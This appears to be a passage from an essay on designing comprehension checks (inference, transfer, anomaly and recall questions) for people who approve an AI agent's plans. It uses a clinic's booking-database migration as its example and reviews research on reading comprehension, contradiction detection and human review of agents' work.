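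One remedy is a pre-test, in which the reviewer answers one transfer question before reading the plan and a similar one afterwards, and the tester looks at the improvement. The method is sound but hard to carry out. The two questions have to be equally hard, which the clinic could check only by trying them on many people in both orders. With two marks available, an improvement of one mark could easily be luck. The reviewer also learns from the first question what to look for in the plan, so the check no longer measures how they would have read it without the pre-test. And an administrator who gets full marks before reading can't improve her score, so she needs inference questions that depend on the times and directions in this plan.

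As with inference questions, it is usually easier to try the question on people who haven't seen the plan. If they have the same background as the reviewer, their results give a rough value for *q*.

The tester can make the question less difficult for the manager by keeping the transfer near, including every fact the manager needs about the new setting, and telling him that the clinic's plan is relevant. The tester can also pair the transfer question with an inference question that relies on the same connection, such as whether the sync does anything with a booking made at 02:03. A manager who answers the inference question correctly but gets the laboratory question wrong probably understands the clinic's sync and has trouble with the new setting, which is no reason to stop him from approving the clinic's plan.

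### When is it worth asking?

Another objection, which better questions can't remove, is that transfer questions ask the manager to design a plan for a laboratory, when his job is to decide whether this plan should go ahead. Designing is harder than judging. He might never think of extending the sync himself, but if shown two versions of the laboratory's plan, he might immediately see that the one with the longer sync is safer. Balepur and colleagues had good reason to ask their students to extend code, since programmers do that all the time, but the clinic's manager may never plan a move.

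This objection seems right for a single plan. An inference question about the clinic's own bookings takes less time and tests the decision he has to make. The laboratory question takes a minute or more just to read, and for most managers the result would be hard to interpret.

The objection is much weaker when an approval covers more than one plan. Suppose the clinic is about to let the agent move its prescriptions, X-rays and staff rota in the same way without asking each time. The manager is approving a method, so he needs to know where it stops working. Prescriptions change after someone writes them, like the numbers on the pharmacy's stock list, so a sync that carries only new records would leave old doses on the new server. A manager who can answer the pharmacy question has a good chance of noticing this before he gives permission, whereas one who understands only that bookings move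 safely to the new server might approve at once.

The same applies if the agent is allowed to adjust a plan while carrying it out. If the copy runs late and the agent decides to move half the receptionists' computers at 02:00 and the rest the next night, the clinic has the same problem as the laboratory, and there may be nobody awake to ask.

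## Anomaly questions: finding an error planted in the plan

Suppose the agent's plan stopped the sync at 01:45 instead of 02:05, and Marta and Joel had never seen another version. Every line would still make sense, and the times would still be in order. Joel would object because he understands that patients keep booking on the old server until 02:00, and nothing would copy across the bookings made after 01:45. Marta doesn't understand this, so 01:45 would look as good to her as any other time.

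Anomaly questions test understanding because a reader can notice that a step won't work only if they have a model of the situation that the step conflicts with. They are also closer to the reviewer's real job than inference questions are. An inference question such as "A patient books at 01:50. Which server has the booking?" directs the reviewer to the weak spot, but someone approving a plan has to find it unaided.

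### How often readers miss a contradiction

Markman (1979), in *Realizing that you don't understand*, gave schoolchildren short essays that contradicted themselves. In one of them, fish at the bottom of the ocean, where there is no light at all, recognise their food by its colour. Even many of the 12-year-olds thought that essays like this made sense. In later experiments Markman had children repeat the sentences, so that both halves of the contradiction were fresh in their minds, or warned them that there was a problem. She concluded that noticing a contradiction takes several steps, which children of this age can carry out but don't carry out unprompted. For the 01:45 plan, the steps would be:

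1. Take in and remember that the sync stops at 01:45 and the site moves at 02:00.
2. Infer that for 15 minutes patients will be booking on the old server with no sync running.
3. Keep this in mind together with what the move needs, which is every booking on the new server.
4. Compare the two.

Adults miss contradictions too, even when they are looking for them. Glenberg and colleagues, who described the illusion of knowing, told their readers to search for contradictions. Readers had the illusion more often when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text than at the end of a shorter one, which may be a concern for anyone who reviews sixty-line plans.

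In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read brief paragraphs containing contradictions and then recall them. Many people missed the contradictions, and in their recall they often left out one or both of the contradictory statements or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch simulated this with the construction-integration model. In their account, these readers understand in the normal way but trust too much in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they already believed.

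A small network with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the plan's summary says the clinic will keep the old database for a week, but the 06:00 line deletes it. Each statement has a link of 1 to itself, and a link of −0.5 joins them because they conflict. If the network contains only these two statements, their values stay equal, so the reader holds both and can notice the conflict. Suppose the reader also believes that careful people keep an old copy for a while. This belief has a link of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the summary, and all three items start at 1. After one pass, the deletion is at 0.33. After two, it is at zero, while the summary is at 0.75 and the belief at 1. This reader remembers a plan that keeps the database for a week.

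In the best-known example of this failure, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. In the first experiment, people missed the error in such questions 52% of the time. In the second, they judged whether statements were true instead of answering questions, and missed the error 27% of the time. A similar question about the clinic's plan might be "After the sync has copied the night's bookings back to the old server, what does the agent delete at 06:00?" A reviewer who knows that the sync goes one way could still reply "the old database".

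Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, confirmed that people overlook many errors of this kind that contradict things they know. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that graduate students in biology and history missed fewer errors in their own subject than in the other, but still missed some.

### Checking a plan against what one knows

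Some faults in a plan contradict another line of it. To find the others, a reviewer has to compare the plan with what they know about servers and patients. Schroeder, Richter and Hoever proposed in *Getting a picture that is both accurate and stable* (2008) that readers routinely check each new piece of information against their knowledge and their current situation model, and add it to the model more readily if it is plausible.

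Seventy psychology students read two long textbook-style chapters, one on attraction and one on smoking. Schroeder and colleagues had put a flaw in the reasoning of 30 sentences in each chapter. One of these sentences reversed cause and effect by saying that a father shows how good his after-dinner cigarette tastes because his children have come to like the idea of smoking. The students then saw test sentences and judged whether the text had stated each one, whether it fitted the text, and whether it was convincing.

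Students remembered the flawed statements about as well as the sound ones, but they were less likely to build the flawed ones into their situation models, at least when they didn't remember reading them. For statements students didn't remember reading, the researchers estimated that a sound one had roughly a 50% chance of being in the model and a flawed one roughly 20%. The students' checking worked only partly, since they still called 54% of the restated flawed sentences convincing, compared with 87% of the sound ones.

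Schroeder and colleagues also found that students were much more likely to be convinced by a flawed statement if it was part of their situation model. Among restated flawed sentences that students remembered reading, those in the situation model had an 84% chance of seeming convincing, compared with 14% for the others. Schroeder and colleagues think that readers stop checking what they have accepted and use it to judge whatever comes next. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that students added the statement to their model because it convinced them. Either way, asking a reviewer to look again at a plan they have already passed is probably a poor test, because the 01:45 line is already part of how they expect the night to go.

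Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the students may also have trusted the chapters because they looked like textbooks. A reviewer whose agent has written forty good plans in a row has a similar reason to check the next one less carefully.

### Planting errors at three levels

A tester can choose how much understanding it takes to find a planted error. Each of the three changes below would go into a separate copy of the clinic's plan.

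| Planted error | What gives it away | Level needed | If the plan went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00: point the booking site at the *spare* server | No other line mentions a spare server | Surface code | The site might have no bookings to show |
| A summary at the top says that the clinic keeps the old database for a week | The 06:00 line deletes it | Textbase | The clinic couldn't go back on the second day, though it expected to |
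| 01:45: stop the sync | Nothing in the text | Situation model | Bookings made between 01:45 and 02:00 vanish from the site at 02:00, and for good at 06:00 |

Marta could catch the first two errors. She only has to notice an odd word to find the spare server, and compare two statements to find the week. The third plan is internally consistent, and it looks well checked because the comparison at 01:30 finds equal counts. But the sync is still running then and no booking has been lost, so the comparison can't show a loss that begins 15 minutes later.

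A result from an anomaly question therefore means little unless we know the level of the planted error. A reviewer who finds eight misnamed servers has shown that they read carefully, but they might still approve the 01:45 plan.

A reviewer who knows the original can also catch the 01:45 error from memory alone. Marta knows that the sync should stop at 02:05, so she would report the difference at once. The tester could write a new plan for her, but it is quicker to put a harmless change into some copies of this one, such as stopping the sync at 02:30. The old server receives no bookings by then, so the extra 25 minutes of syncing make no difference. Marta would probably flag both copies, while Joel would flag only the one with the earlier time.

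Afterwards, the tester should tell the reviewer which plans contained errors, because Bottoms and colleagues found that people who overlooked an error in a question were more likely to give it as an answer later. The tester must also keep the altered copies away from the agent, which might execute one.

### Why sound plans have to be in the mix

If every plan in the check contains an error, a reviewer can get full marks by objecting to everything. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people noticed more Moses-type distortions when the questions were in a hard-to-read font, but they also answered fewer undistorted questions correctly. An experiment that used only distorted questions would have missed this drop in correct answers.

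If the test includes sound plans, the tester can calculate d′ by using the rate at which the reviewer flags plans in place of the yes-rate. For example, three reviewers might each see ten altered plans and ten sound ones.

| Altered plans flagged | Sound plans flagged | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.84 − (−0.84) | 1.68 |
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.28 − 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Equal rates | 0 |

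If we scored only the altered plans, the last reviewer would rank highest and the first reviewer lowest. When we also count the sound plans, the reviewer who flagged 8 altered plans and 2 sound ones is clearly best at telling the two kinds apart.

That doesn't settle which reviewer the clinic should choose. The reviewer who flagged 9 and 7 would let through only one bad plan in ten, and the clinic may think a lost booking is worse than a delay. But this reviewer would also hold up most of the good plans, and colleagues would soon start avoiding the review. The clinic could ask the reviewer who flagged 8 and 2 to object a little more readily, but no change of attitude would make the other reviewer better at recognising a faulty plan.

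There were so few plans that flagging one more altered plan would have raised the first reviewer's d′ to 2.12. A flag also counts regardless of the reason for it, so the tester should record separately whether the reviewer pointed to the right line. A reviewer who rejects the 01:45 plan because four hours seems too short to keep the old database hasn't found the planted error.

It is surprisingly hard to write a sound plan. The clinic's original isn't one, as the plan map showed. Nothing stops the switch if the counts differ, and the sync may ignore a patient who moves her appointment. A reviewer who flags the original for either reason is right, and a tester who marks it as a false alarm is penalising understanding. So the sound copies need repairs, such as "01:30: compare record counts and stop if they differ" and a sync that copies changed bookings as well as new ones. The altered copies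 need the same repairs, or the reviewer could tell the two apart by them. The question can deal with the remaining gaps by stating what to assume:

> Assume that every step runs on time and that only the booking site uses the database. Does this plan contain a mistake? If so, which line is it in, and what would go wrong?

### Checking what an agent has done

Two experiments from 2026 bear on how well people find errors in an agent's work, but both involved finished or ongoing work rather than a plan awaiting approval.

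In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a diagram of an agent's work helps people check that work. Twenty regular users of AI agents watched replays of completed tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In some sessions they saw only the prompt, a progress list and the results. In others they could also open a workflow, a graph much like a plan map that showed the agent's steps and what passed from one to the next. They then judged whether the agent had completed the task correctly and described its approach.

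The workflow improved understanding. People answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with it, compared with 57% without it, and recalled 94% of the agent's main steps instead of 78%. Their judgements of the result also improved, from 7 correct out of 23 sessions to 15 out of 23, though the gain depended on the error.

| Task | What had gone wrong | Correct without the workflow | Correct with it |
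|---|---|---|---|
| Screen CVs | The agent took a fictional place to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the relevant articles with the others | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add customer reviews | The agent read the existing reviews, then added every review anyway | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The workflow helped most when the mistake was visible in the graph as a missing or misdirected branch. It helped little with the fictional place, because spotting it required some knowledge of geography. The customer reviews error is the most similar to the one in the clinic's plan. The agent looked at the list of existing reviews but did nothing with it, just as the clinic's agent compares two counts and then moves the site regardless of the result. Most people missed the reviews error even with the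 graph.

One participant approved the CV screening because there were three CVs and three rows in the results, "so I assumed it worked". The clinic's 01:30 comparison has the same weakness. People who compared different sources of evidence, such as the prompt and the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10. Wu and colleagues observed these habits rather than assigning them, so people who check more carefully may be better at judging anyway.

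Every run that participants judged contained an error, so the right answer was always that the task had failed. The main result therefore can't distinguish between people getting better at recognising a bad run and people becoming more suspicious of all runs. Suppose that people without the workflow would have rejected 10% of sound runs, and people with it 35%. Then both groups would have had a d′ of about 0.77, and the whole improvement would have been a change in the cutoff for rejecting a run. Suspicion can't explain the better answers about the process, so some real gain in judgement seems likely, but measuring it would require including sound runs.

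In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), the errors were the agent's own mistakes. Sixteen people each used two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One version worked in a single pass and then summarised what it had done. The other paused at each step to explain it, show the formula and let the user make corrections. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. Researchers counted five kinds of remark in these explanations: steps or outcomes, reasons for a change, formulas, particular cells or values, and places where the agent had gone wrong.

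People who had followed the agent step by step gave fuller explanations, averaging 4.38 such remarks against 2.94. After using the single-pass agent, people mostly named errors. So people can say that something went wrong without being able to say much about how the agent worked, just as someone can see that a column of prices is wrong without knowing which formula produced it. This is a good reason to ask what would go wrong as well as which line is at fault.

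The fuller explanations didn't come with better spreadsheets. People completed 53% of the subtasks with the stepwise agent and 50% with the other. They noticed slightly more problems per session with the stepwise agent (2.12 against 1.75), but Sabouri and colleagues don't report that this difference was statistically reliable. These counts also don't show what share of the problems people found, because the problems hadn't been planted. One participant said they trusted the stepwise agent more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

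### What a miss or a catch can mean

A reviewer who misses the 01:45 error may understand the plan but have failed to apply what they know. In one experiment in *Text validation*, people judging whether sentences were consistent with what they had read overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the next experiment, people asked directly about the same points were as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the others, so they had the knowledge they needed to notice the problem. Some readers also notice an error but don't report it. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, found that 9- and 12-year-olds all slowed down at inconsistent sentences, but the older children were more likely to report them afterwards.

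When a reviewer misses the error, the tester can ask direct questions to find out why. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* compares two explanations for a child's miss: the child never took in both statements, or took them in but never compared them. To tell which applies to a reviewer, the tester can ask when the sync stops, when the site moves, and then which server will have a booking made at 01:50. A reviewer who gets all three right understands the plan but didn't use that understanding during the review, and needs more time per plan or fewer plans in a day. A reviewer who knows both times but gets the booking wrong needs someone to explain the sync.

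The clinic loses the same bookings whether a reviewer misses the error through inattention or through not understanding the plan. The anomaly question underrates an inattentive reviewer's understanding, but it predicts reasonably well what they will let through.

Catching the error can also make a reviewer seem to understand more than she does. A technician may have learned years ago that a sync must outlast the switch, and she can apply this rule to the 01:45 plan without thinking about patients. To test for more than that, the tester could use a copy in which the site moves at 02:00 and the sync stops at 02:05, as usual, but the all-night telephone booking line moves only at 03:00. This plan satisfies her rule but loses every telephone booking made between 02:05 and 03:00. To see this, a reviewer has to follow the bookings rather than check for the familiar mistake. The tester can also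 ask whose booking would go missing, which a reviewer can't answer from the rule alone.

Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make. A tester tends to change one line of a good plan, so the other lines still give clues to the error. An agent that wrongly believes the sync runs both ways would write the whole plan around that belief, and no line would contradict it. Wu and colleagues avoided some of this problem by giving an agent several prompts for each task and keeping runs that had really gone wrong. The clinic could have its agent draft the move ten times and let a database administrator pick out the faulty drafts. That would still miss mistakes the administrator doesn't recognise, such as overlooking a reminder program that nobody remembers installing.

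Errors are also much more common in a check than at work. Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught more errors when a larger share of the questions contained one. A reviewer who knows that half the plans are faulty will read each one with a suspicion that is hard to keep up when the last forty were fine. So a good score on an anomaly check probably overstates how many faulty plans the reviewer would stop at work.

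## Whether the question types measure different things

If everyone at the clinic answered recall, inference, transfer and anomaly questions, the people who did well on one type would probably do well on the others. Careful readers remember more and also reason better about what they have read, and anyone who knows about databases has an advantage on all four types. If scores on the four types were almost perfectly correlated, the clinic could ask only a few recall questions, which are easy to write and mark.

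### One ability or several?

Researchers have debated since the 1940s whether reading tests measure one ability or several. They have mostly relied on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the fewest underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. If people's scores on recall and inference questions always rise and fall together, one ability is enough to explain both.

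Frederick Davis, an American educational psychologist, applied the method to reading tests in his 1941 dissertation and concluded that comprehension consists of several skills. In 1968 he wrote questions for eight supposed skills, and found the best evidence that two were separate, knowing the meanings of words and drawing inferences. Donald Spearritt reanalysed those results in 1972 and found four factors, but three of them overlapped so much that only word knowledge was clearly distinct.

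Marcia Davis (2006), in *Effects of Text Markers and Familiarity on Component Structures of Text-Based Representations*, lists three reanalyses, from 1973, 1978 and 1989, that found a single factor in Frederick Davis's data. She also describes a compromise in which comprehension is a hierarchy, with one general skill at the top and more specific skills below it.

One reason for the disagreement is that short tests are noisy, which makes any two of them look less alike than the abilities behind them. The usual correction uses each test's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that shows how far people would keep the same ranking on an equivalent test:

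observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Suppose that the clinic's recall questions have a reliability of 0.7, its inference questions have a reliability of 0.6, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. The true correlation between the two abilities is then 0.5 / √0.42, or about 0.77, which is high enough that a factor analyst might well treat them as one ability. But if both abilities follow bell curves, 22% of the people in the top half for recall would still be in the bottom half for inference. A check with only recall questions would pass all of these people, including Marta.

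Test makers can also produce a single factor by the way they choose questions. According to Davis, the makers of traditional comprehension tests aimed for high reliability and few distinct factors. A common way to do this is to drop any question that correlates poorly with the rest of the test. For example, a draft check might have eight questions about the times in the clinic's plan and two about what happens to bookings. If knowing the times and following the bookings are unrelated abilities, and any two questions about the same thing correlate at 0.36, each question about times would correlate with the rest of the test at 0.51, and each question about bookings at only 0.07. A tester who dropped the weakly correlated questions would lose both questions about bookings and keep eight that consistently measure one thing.

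Factor analysis also answers a slightly different question from the clinic's. It shows whether people who do better on one type of question tend to do better on another, whereas the clinic wants to know what one manager has understood about one plan. A manager who reads well in general could have a good situation model of a plan for the staff rota but only a textbase for the database move.

Kintsch's theory predicts some overlap between recall and understanding, because a reader with a good situation model can rebuild forgotten statements, as Joel did with the time the sync stops, and so do better on a free recall test. Walter Kintsch and Eileen Kintsch wrote in 2005, in a passage Davis quotes, that "there is no uniform comprehension process to be measured". They concluded that testers should assess the components of comprehension separately.

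### Moving one score at a time

Marcia Davis tried to do that for her dissertation at the University of Maryland. She had 236 ninth-grade students each read a short text and then rate how similar 11 of its concepts were to one another, which makes 55 pairs. A student's ratings show how they have organised the concepts in their mind. Davis used the ratings to calculate one score for the textbase and one for the situation model.

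She then varied the texts. Some had signals that made their organisation clearer, and the topic was either familiar (America) or unfamiliar (Sri Lanka). Students who read the more coherent texts had higher textbase scores, and those who read about the familiar topic had higher situation model scores.

This is better evidence than a correlation, since two measures of the same thing should respond to the same changes. To show that the two scores are completely separate, she would also need to find that clearer organisation doesn't affect the situation model score and that familiarity doesn't affect the textbase score, and she doesn't claim this in her summary of the results. Familiarity is also a problem for every question type. Here, a student who already knows a lot about America could rate the concepts sensibly without learning much from the text.

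### When an agent writes the code

Balepur and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of question types with AI users. Students built a web game like noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. Half the students worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that questions would follow.

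Afterwards the students answered six recall questions and six reasoning questions. They couldn't look at their code, except for pieces shown in a question. In the recall questions, they picked out names that appeared in their code and chose which of two snippets that did the same job was theirs. The reasoning questions were about what a piece of their code was for, or how the website would change if that piece changed.

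| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 | < 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.916 |

The gap between chatbot users and agent users was by far the largest on the question about the two snippets. Only memory for the form of the code could help with that question, as with Fletcher and Chrysler's choice between "carpet" and "rug". Chatbot users had typed or adapted the code themselves and almost always recognised it, while agent users did little better than chance. The two groups did equally well on the what-if questions, which come closest to testing a situation model.

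At face value, the agent users were more like Joel than Marta. They couldn't say what was in the code, but they could predict what it would do. This is the opposite of the usual worry about reviewers, so other explanations for the result are worth considering.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that the what-if questions may have been too easy. The scores don't support this very well, since chatbot users scored 75% on them, their lowest score on any question type.

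They also suggest that agent users may have understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. That seems plausible, because both groups could try out the game as they worked, and someone who has watched a board fill up knows roughly what a missing row would look like. If so, what-if questions tested knowledge that students could get without reading any code. A clinic manager can't try out the plan before approving it, unless the clinic rehearses it on spare servers.

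A third possibility is that students worked out the answers on the spot, using what they already knew about websites. One question displayed the line of the page that shows whose turn it is and asked what would happen if only the line's identifying label changed. The game's script finds the line by its label, so the line would never update. Anyone who knows how scripts find things on a page could answer this about an unfamiliar website.

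But the questions about purpose also displayed the code, and agent users did worse on those. The code itself may have differed between the two groups. In one pair of examples from the paper, the agent user's function for drawing the board also wrote a log message and updated the status line, while the chatbot user's function only drew the board, which makes its purpose easier to see. The researchers compared questions from the two groups and found no difference in difficulty, but they looked at only three of each type.

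Finally, the what-if result could be partly luck. Each group had only 27 students, and each student answered at most three what-if questions. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from about 18 points in the chatbot users' favour to about 16 in the agent users' favour. A rough calculation that treats the scores as independent shows that the what-if gap was reliably smaller than the gap on recognising one's own code, but not reliably smaller than the gaps on names or purpose. So the study gives good evidence that two groups can differ more in memory for form than in what-if reasoning, but only weak evidence that what-if questions measure something different from questions about purpose.

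### Did understanding help students extend their code?

After the questions, both groups had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game, such as a reset button, this time with only the chatbot. The group that had used the agent did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant.

Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. Agent users started from better code but understood it less. To test this, the researchers estimated how much of the agent's effect on the extension scores, measured from 0 to 1, passed through each route:

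0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (lower comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038.

The two main effects were statistically significant, and the total was not. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they could randomly assign only which tool students used, the agent or the chatbot, and not how well students understood the code. Students who answered the questions well may also have been better at extending code for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for scores on a background quiz about web programming, which reduces this problem.

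In the same paper, a student's group and background together explained about 40% of the differences in comprehension scores, and adding the accuracy of the first version of the game raised this only to 42%. This makes it unlikely that chatbot users scored higher because their less complete games led to easier questions. For the extension task, the paper gives two values for the best model, 34% in the text and 22% in a figure caption. Both are much higher than the 5% explained by group and background alone.

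These analyses combine all 12 questions into one comprehension score, so they don't show whether the score's predictive power comes from the recall questions or the reasoning questions. That is the comparison a question writer most needs.

The students' own ratings were fairly informative. Their ratings of how well they understood their code explained about a third of the differences in comprehension scores, and their ratings of how easily they could add features explained about a fifth of the differences on the extension task. But these figures pool the two groups, and agent users rated their understanding lower and scored lower. Some of the agreement could come from students knowing they hadn't written the code rather than judging their own understanding accurately.

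### Different measures, different verdicts

Researchers who study how programmers understand code face the same choice of measures as clinicians. Balepur and colleagues list five that earlier experiments used.

| Measure of understanding code | Nearest equivalent for a plan |
|---|---|
| Remember what the code says | Recall question |
| Work out step by step what the code does | Inference question |
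| Find the fault in the code | Anomaly question |
| Add something to the code | Transfer question |
| Rate one's own understanding | Asking Marta whether she understands the plan |

The choice of question type greatly affects the conclusion. If the researchers had used only the extension task, they would have concluded that the agent made no difference, but if they had asked students only which snippet was their own, the agent would have looked very harmful.

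Marvin Wyrich, Justus Bogner and Stefan Wagner reviewed 95 code comprehension experiments from 1979 to 2019. They found that the designs varied greatly and that there was little basic research on whether the results are comparable. Someone who reads that a tool "improves understanding" should therefore check how the experimenters measured understanding.

### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers learned rather than what they knew about their own code, so their quiz is closer to a set of transfer questions. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who had never used Trio, a set of Python tools that lets a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took the quiz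 without AI, and unlike the students with the web game, they knew it was coming.

The quiz had 14 questions of three kinds. Debugging questions asked people to find and explain errors, code reading questions asked what a piece of code does, and conceptual questions asked about the principles behind Trio. The researchers left out code-writing questions because a small syntax error would have lost people marks, even though AI or a web search can easily fix it. For a similar reason, the clinic shouldn't ask its manager to write the command that stops the sync.

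The AI group scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, so the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. A chart description on the same page gives the higher average as about 65%, which doesn't change the finding.

Anthropic also reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, without saying by how much. The researchers think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, debugging questions partly measure practice at dealing with failure, which people don't get by reading correct code. Finding the 01:45 error in the clinic's plan may depend on similar practice.

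The quiz can't settle whether the three kinds of question measure different abilities, because of how Shen and Tamkin chose the questions. They tried out five versions using item response theory, which models each person's chance of answering each question correctly. In its common form, the chance is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The formula has only one ability in it, and the researchers made sure that every question correlated well enough with the overall score. This gave them a consistent quiz for comparing two groups. It also favours questions that measure the same thing, as in the example with eight questions about times and two about bookings.

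They also made sure that nobody could work out the answer to one question from another. It is easy to get this wrong when writing questions about a plan. If the clinic asks "Which server does the site use after 02:00?" and then "Which server has a booking made at 02:30?", knowing the answer to the first helps a reviewer answer the second.

### Can people answer without reading the plan?

Two question types can give different results simply because general knowledge is enough to answer one of them. In the early 1970s Jaap Tuinman examined five widely used school reading tests and found that students could answer many of the questions without seeing the passages. In 1990 Stuart Katz and colleagues gave students reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. Each question had five options, so guessing would give a score of about 20%, and the students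 scored well above that.

Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin replied in 1994 that this didn't make the test invalid. They found that features of the passages helped predict how hard the questions were, which would not happen if test takers were ignoring the passages. Both sides could be right, since reading the passage may help with a question that is still partly answerable without it.

Balepur and colleagues had two students answer the recall questions without seeing the code, but the students gave only 24 answers between them. They got 38% right, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 57% if we treat the answers as independent. People who haven't seen the code might therefore still get slightly more than half of the questions right. The researchers report no such trial for their reasoning questions, where general knowledge of websites was more likely to help.

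Trying the clinic's questions on people who haven't read the plan shows more if a similar group who have read it answers them too. Here are invented results for two groups of 12:

| Question | Right without the plan | Right with the plan | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan compare counts before the site moves? | 10 | 11 | Drop it, because general knowledge is enough |
| When does the sync stop? | 0 | 10 | Keep it as a recall question |
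| Whose bookings are in the list at 04:10? (five options) | 3 | 8 | Keep it as an inference question |
| What would the sync do if the two servers swapped names? | 2 | 2 | Rewrite it, because it is unclear or too hard |

Twelve people are enough to catch a bad question but not to measure a slight weakness. With five options, about two or three of the 12 should guess correctly, and six or more would do so by luck only about 2% of the time. If six people who have never seen the plan know whose bookings are in the list, the wording probably gives the answer away.

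Even when a question passes this trial, the answer depends on what the reviewer already knows. In the web game study, students with higher background scores also had higher comprehension scores, with both the agent and the chatbot. The background quiz had one question for each combination of three web languages and four skills, such as remembering syntax or tracing what code does. The clinic could use something much shorter, such as "A program copies new files from computer A to computer B. Someone adds a file on B. Will it appear on A?" A manager who gets this wrong needs to learn what a one-way copy is before anyone can judge how well he read the plan. Like any pre-test, the question also hints at where to look, so it is better to ask it well before he reads the plan.

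### Does a good score predict catching a bad plan?

Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin tested whether a reviewer who does well on a given type of question will stop more bad plans, which is what the clinic most wants to know.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, came closer, because they measured both understanding and the ability to find flaws in a plan. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so they had to make up a substitute for that information. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent a rule for who leaves, based on things like working hours, and then train the model on the same information.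 The model would learn the invented rule and look very accurate.

The researchers then scored how well people understood what they had made. People with more experience in data science averaged 51%, and the others 22%. Nearly all of this difference came from questions about how the model worked. The instructions stated whether the data recorded who had left, and 5 of 8 experienced people and 7 of 12 others answered a question about this correctly. But 4 of 7 experienced people could explain what information their model used, compared with 1 of 10 others. As with the LISP texts, expertise helped people understand more than it helped them remember a stated fact, though the groups were tiny.

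Each person also improved a plan for a different analysis, without AI. The plan was presented as an agent's work, but the researchers had planted five flaws in it, and people caught about two on average. Twelve of the 20 noticed that the plan dropped everyone who had never used a product, although its purpose was to find out who was using it. Only four objected that it treated an arbitrary cut-off as proof of a relationship. All 20 then reviewed a finished analysis, and none noticed that the write-up never mentioned its main result, which was that there was almost no relationship.

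Ma and colleagues don't report whether the people who understood their own model better also caught more flaws in the plan. With 20 people, the correlation between the two scores would have to be about 0.44 or more to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation might reflect general skill at data analysis, because the understanding questions were about the model and the planted flaws were in a plan for something else. Nobody reviewed a sound plan, so some of the catches could reflect a tendency to object to any plan.

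A better test would have reviewers answer all four types of question about one plan, then review a mix of sound and faulty plans on similar subjects. The researchers could then correlate reviewers' scores on each type with their d′ on the plans. They would need about 85 reviewers for a good chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, and more to show that one type of question predicts d′ better than another.

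## Putting the check together and scoring it

The agent is due to start at 22:00, and the clinic might have 15 minutes in the afternoon to find out whether its manager understands the plan. That is probably enough for ten short questions: two recall, six inference and two anomaly.

At least three of the inference questions should be what-ifs about steps where a mistake would lose bookings, and one should be a question the plan leaves open. The anomaly questions use two repaired copies of the plan, one that stops the sync at 01:45 and one with a harmless change. A transfer question is worth adding only if the approval will also cover other moves.

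The clinic should repeat the check for each plan that would be hard to undo and skip it for the rest. Testing each reviewer only once isn't enough, because people who are careful about one thing aren't necessarily careful about another. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some type of agent action, such as a destructive command, without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different.

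### Should the reviewer see the plan?

Guerrero and Wiley (2018), in *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance*, gave 96 undergraduates science texts on subjects such as ice ages and food allergies, then a multiple-choice test. The half who kept the texts during the test did much better than the others on questions whose answers were in the text (*d* = 0.94), but no better on inference questions.

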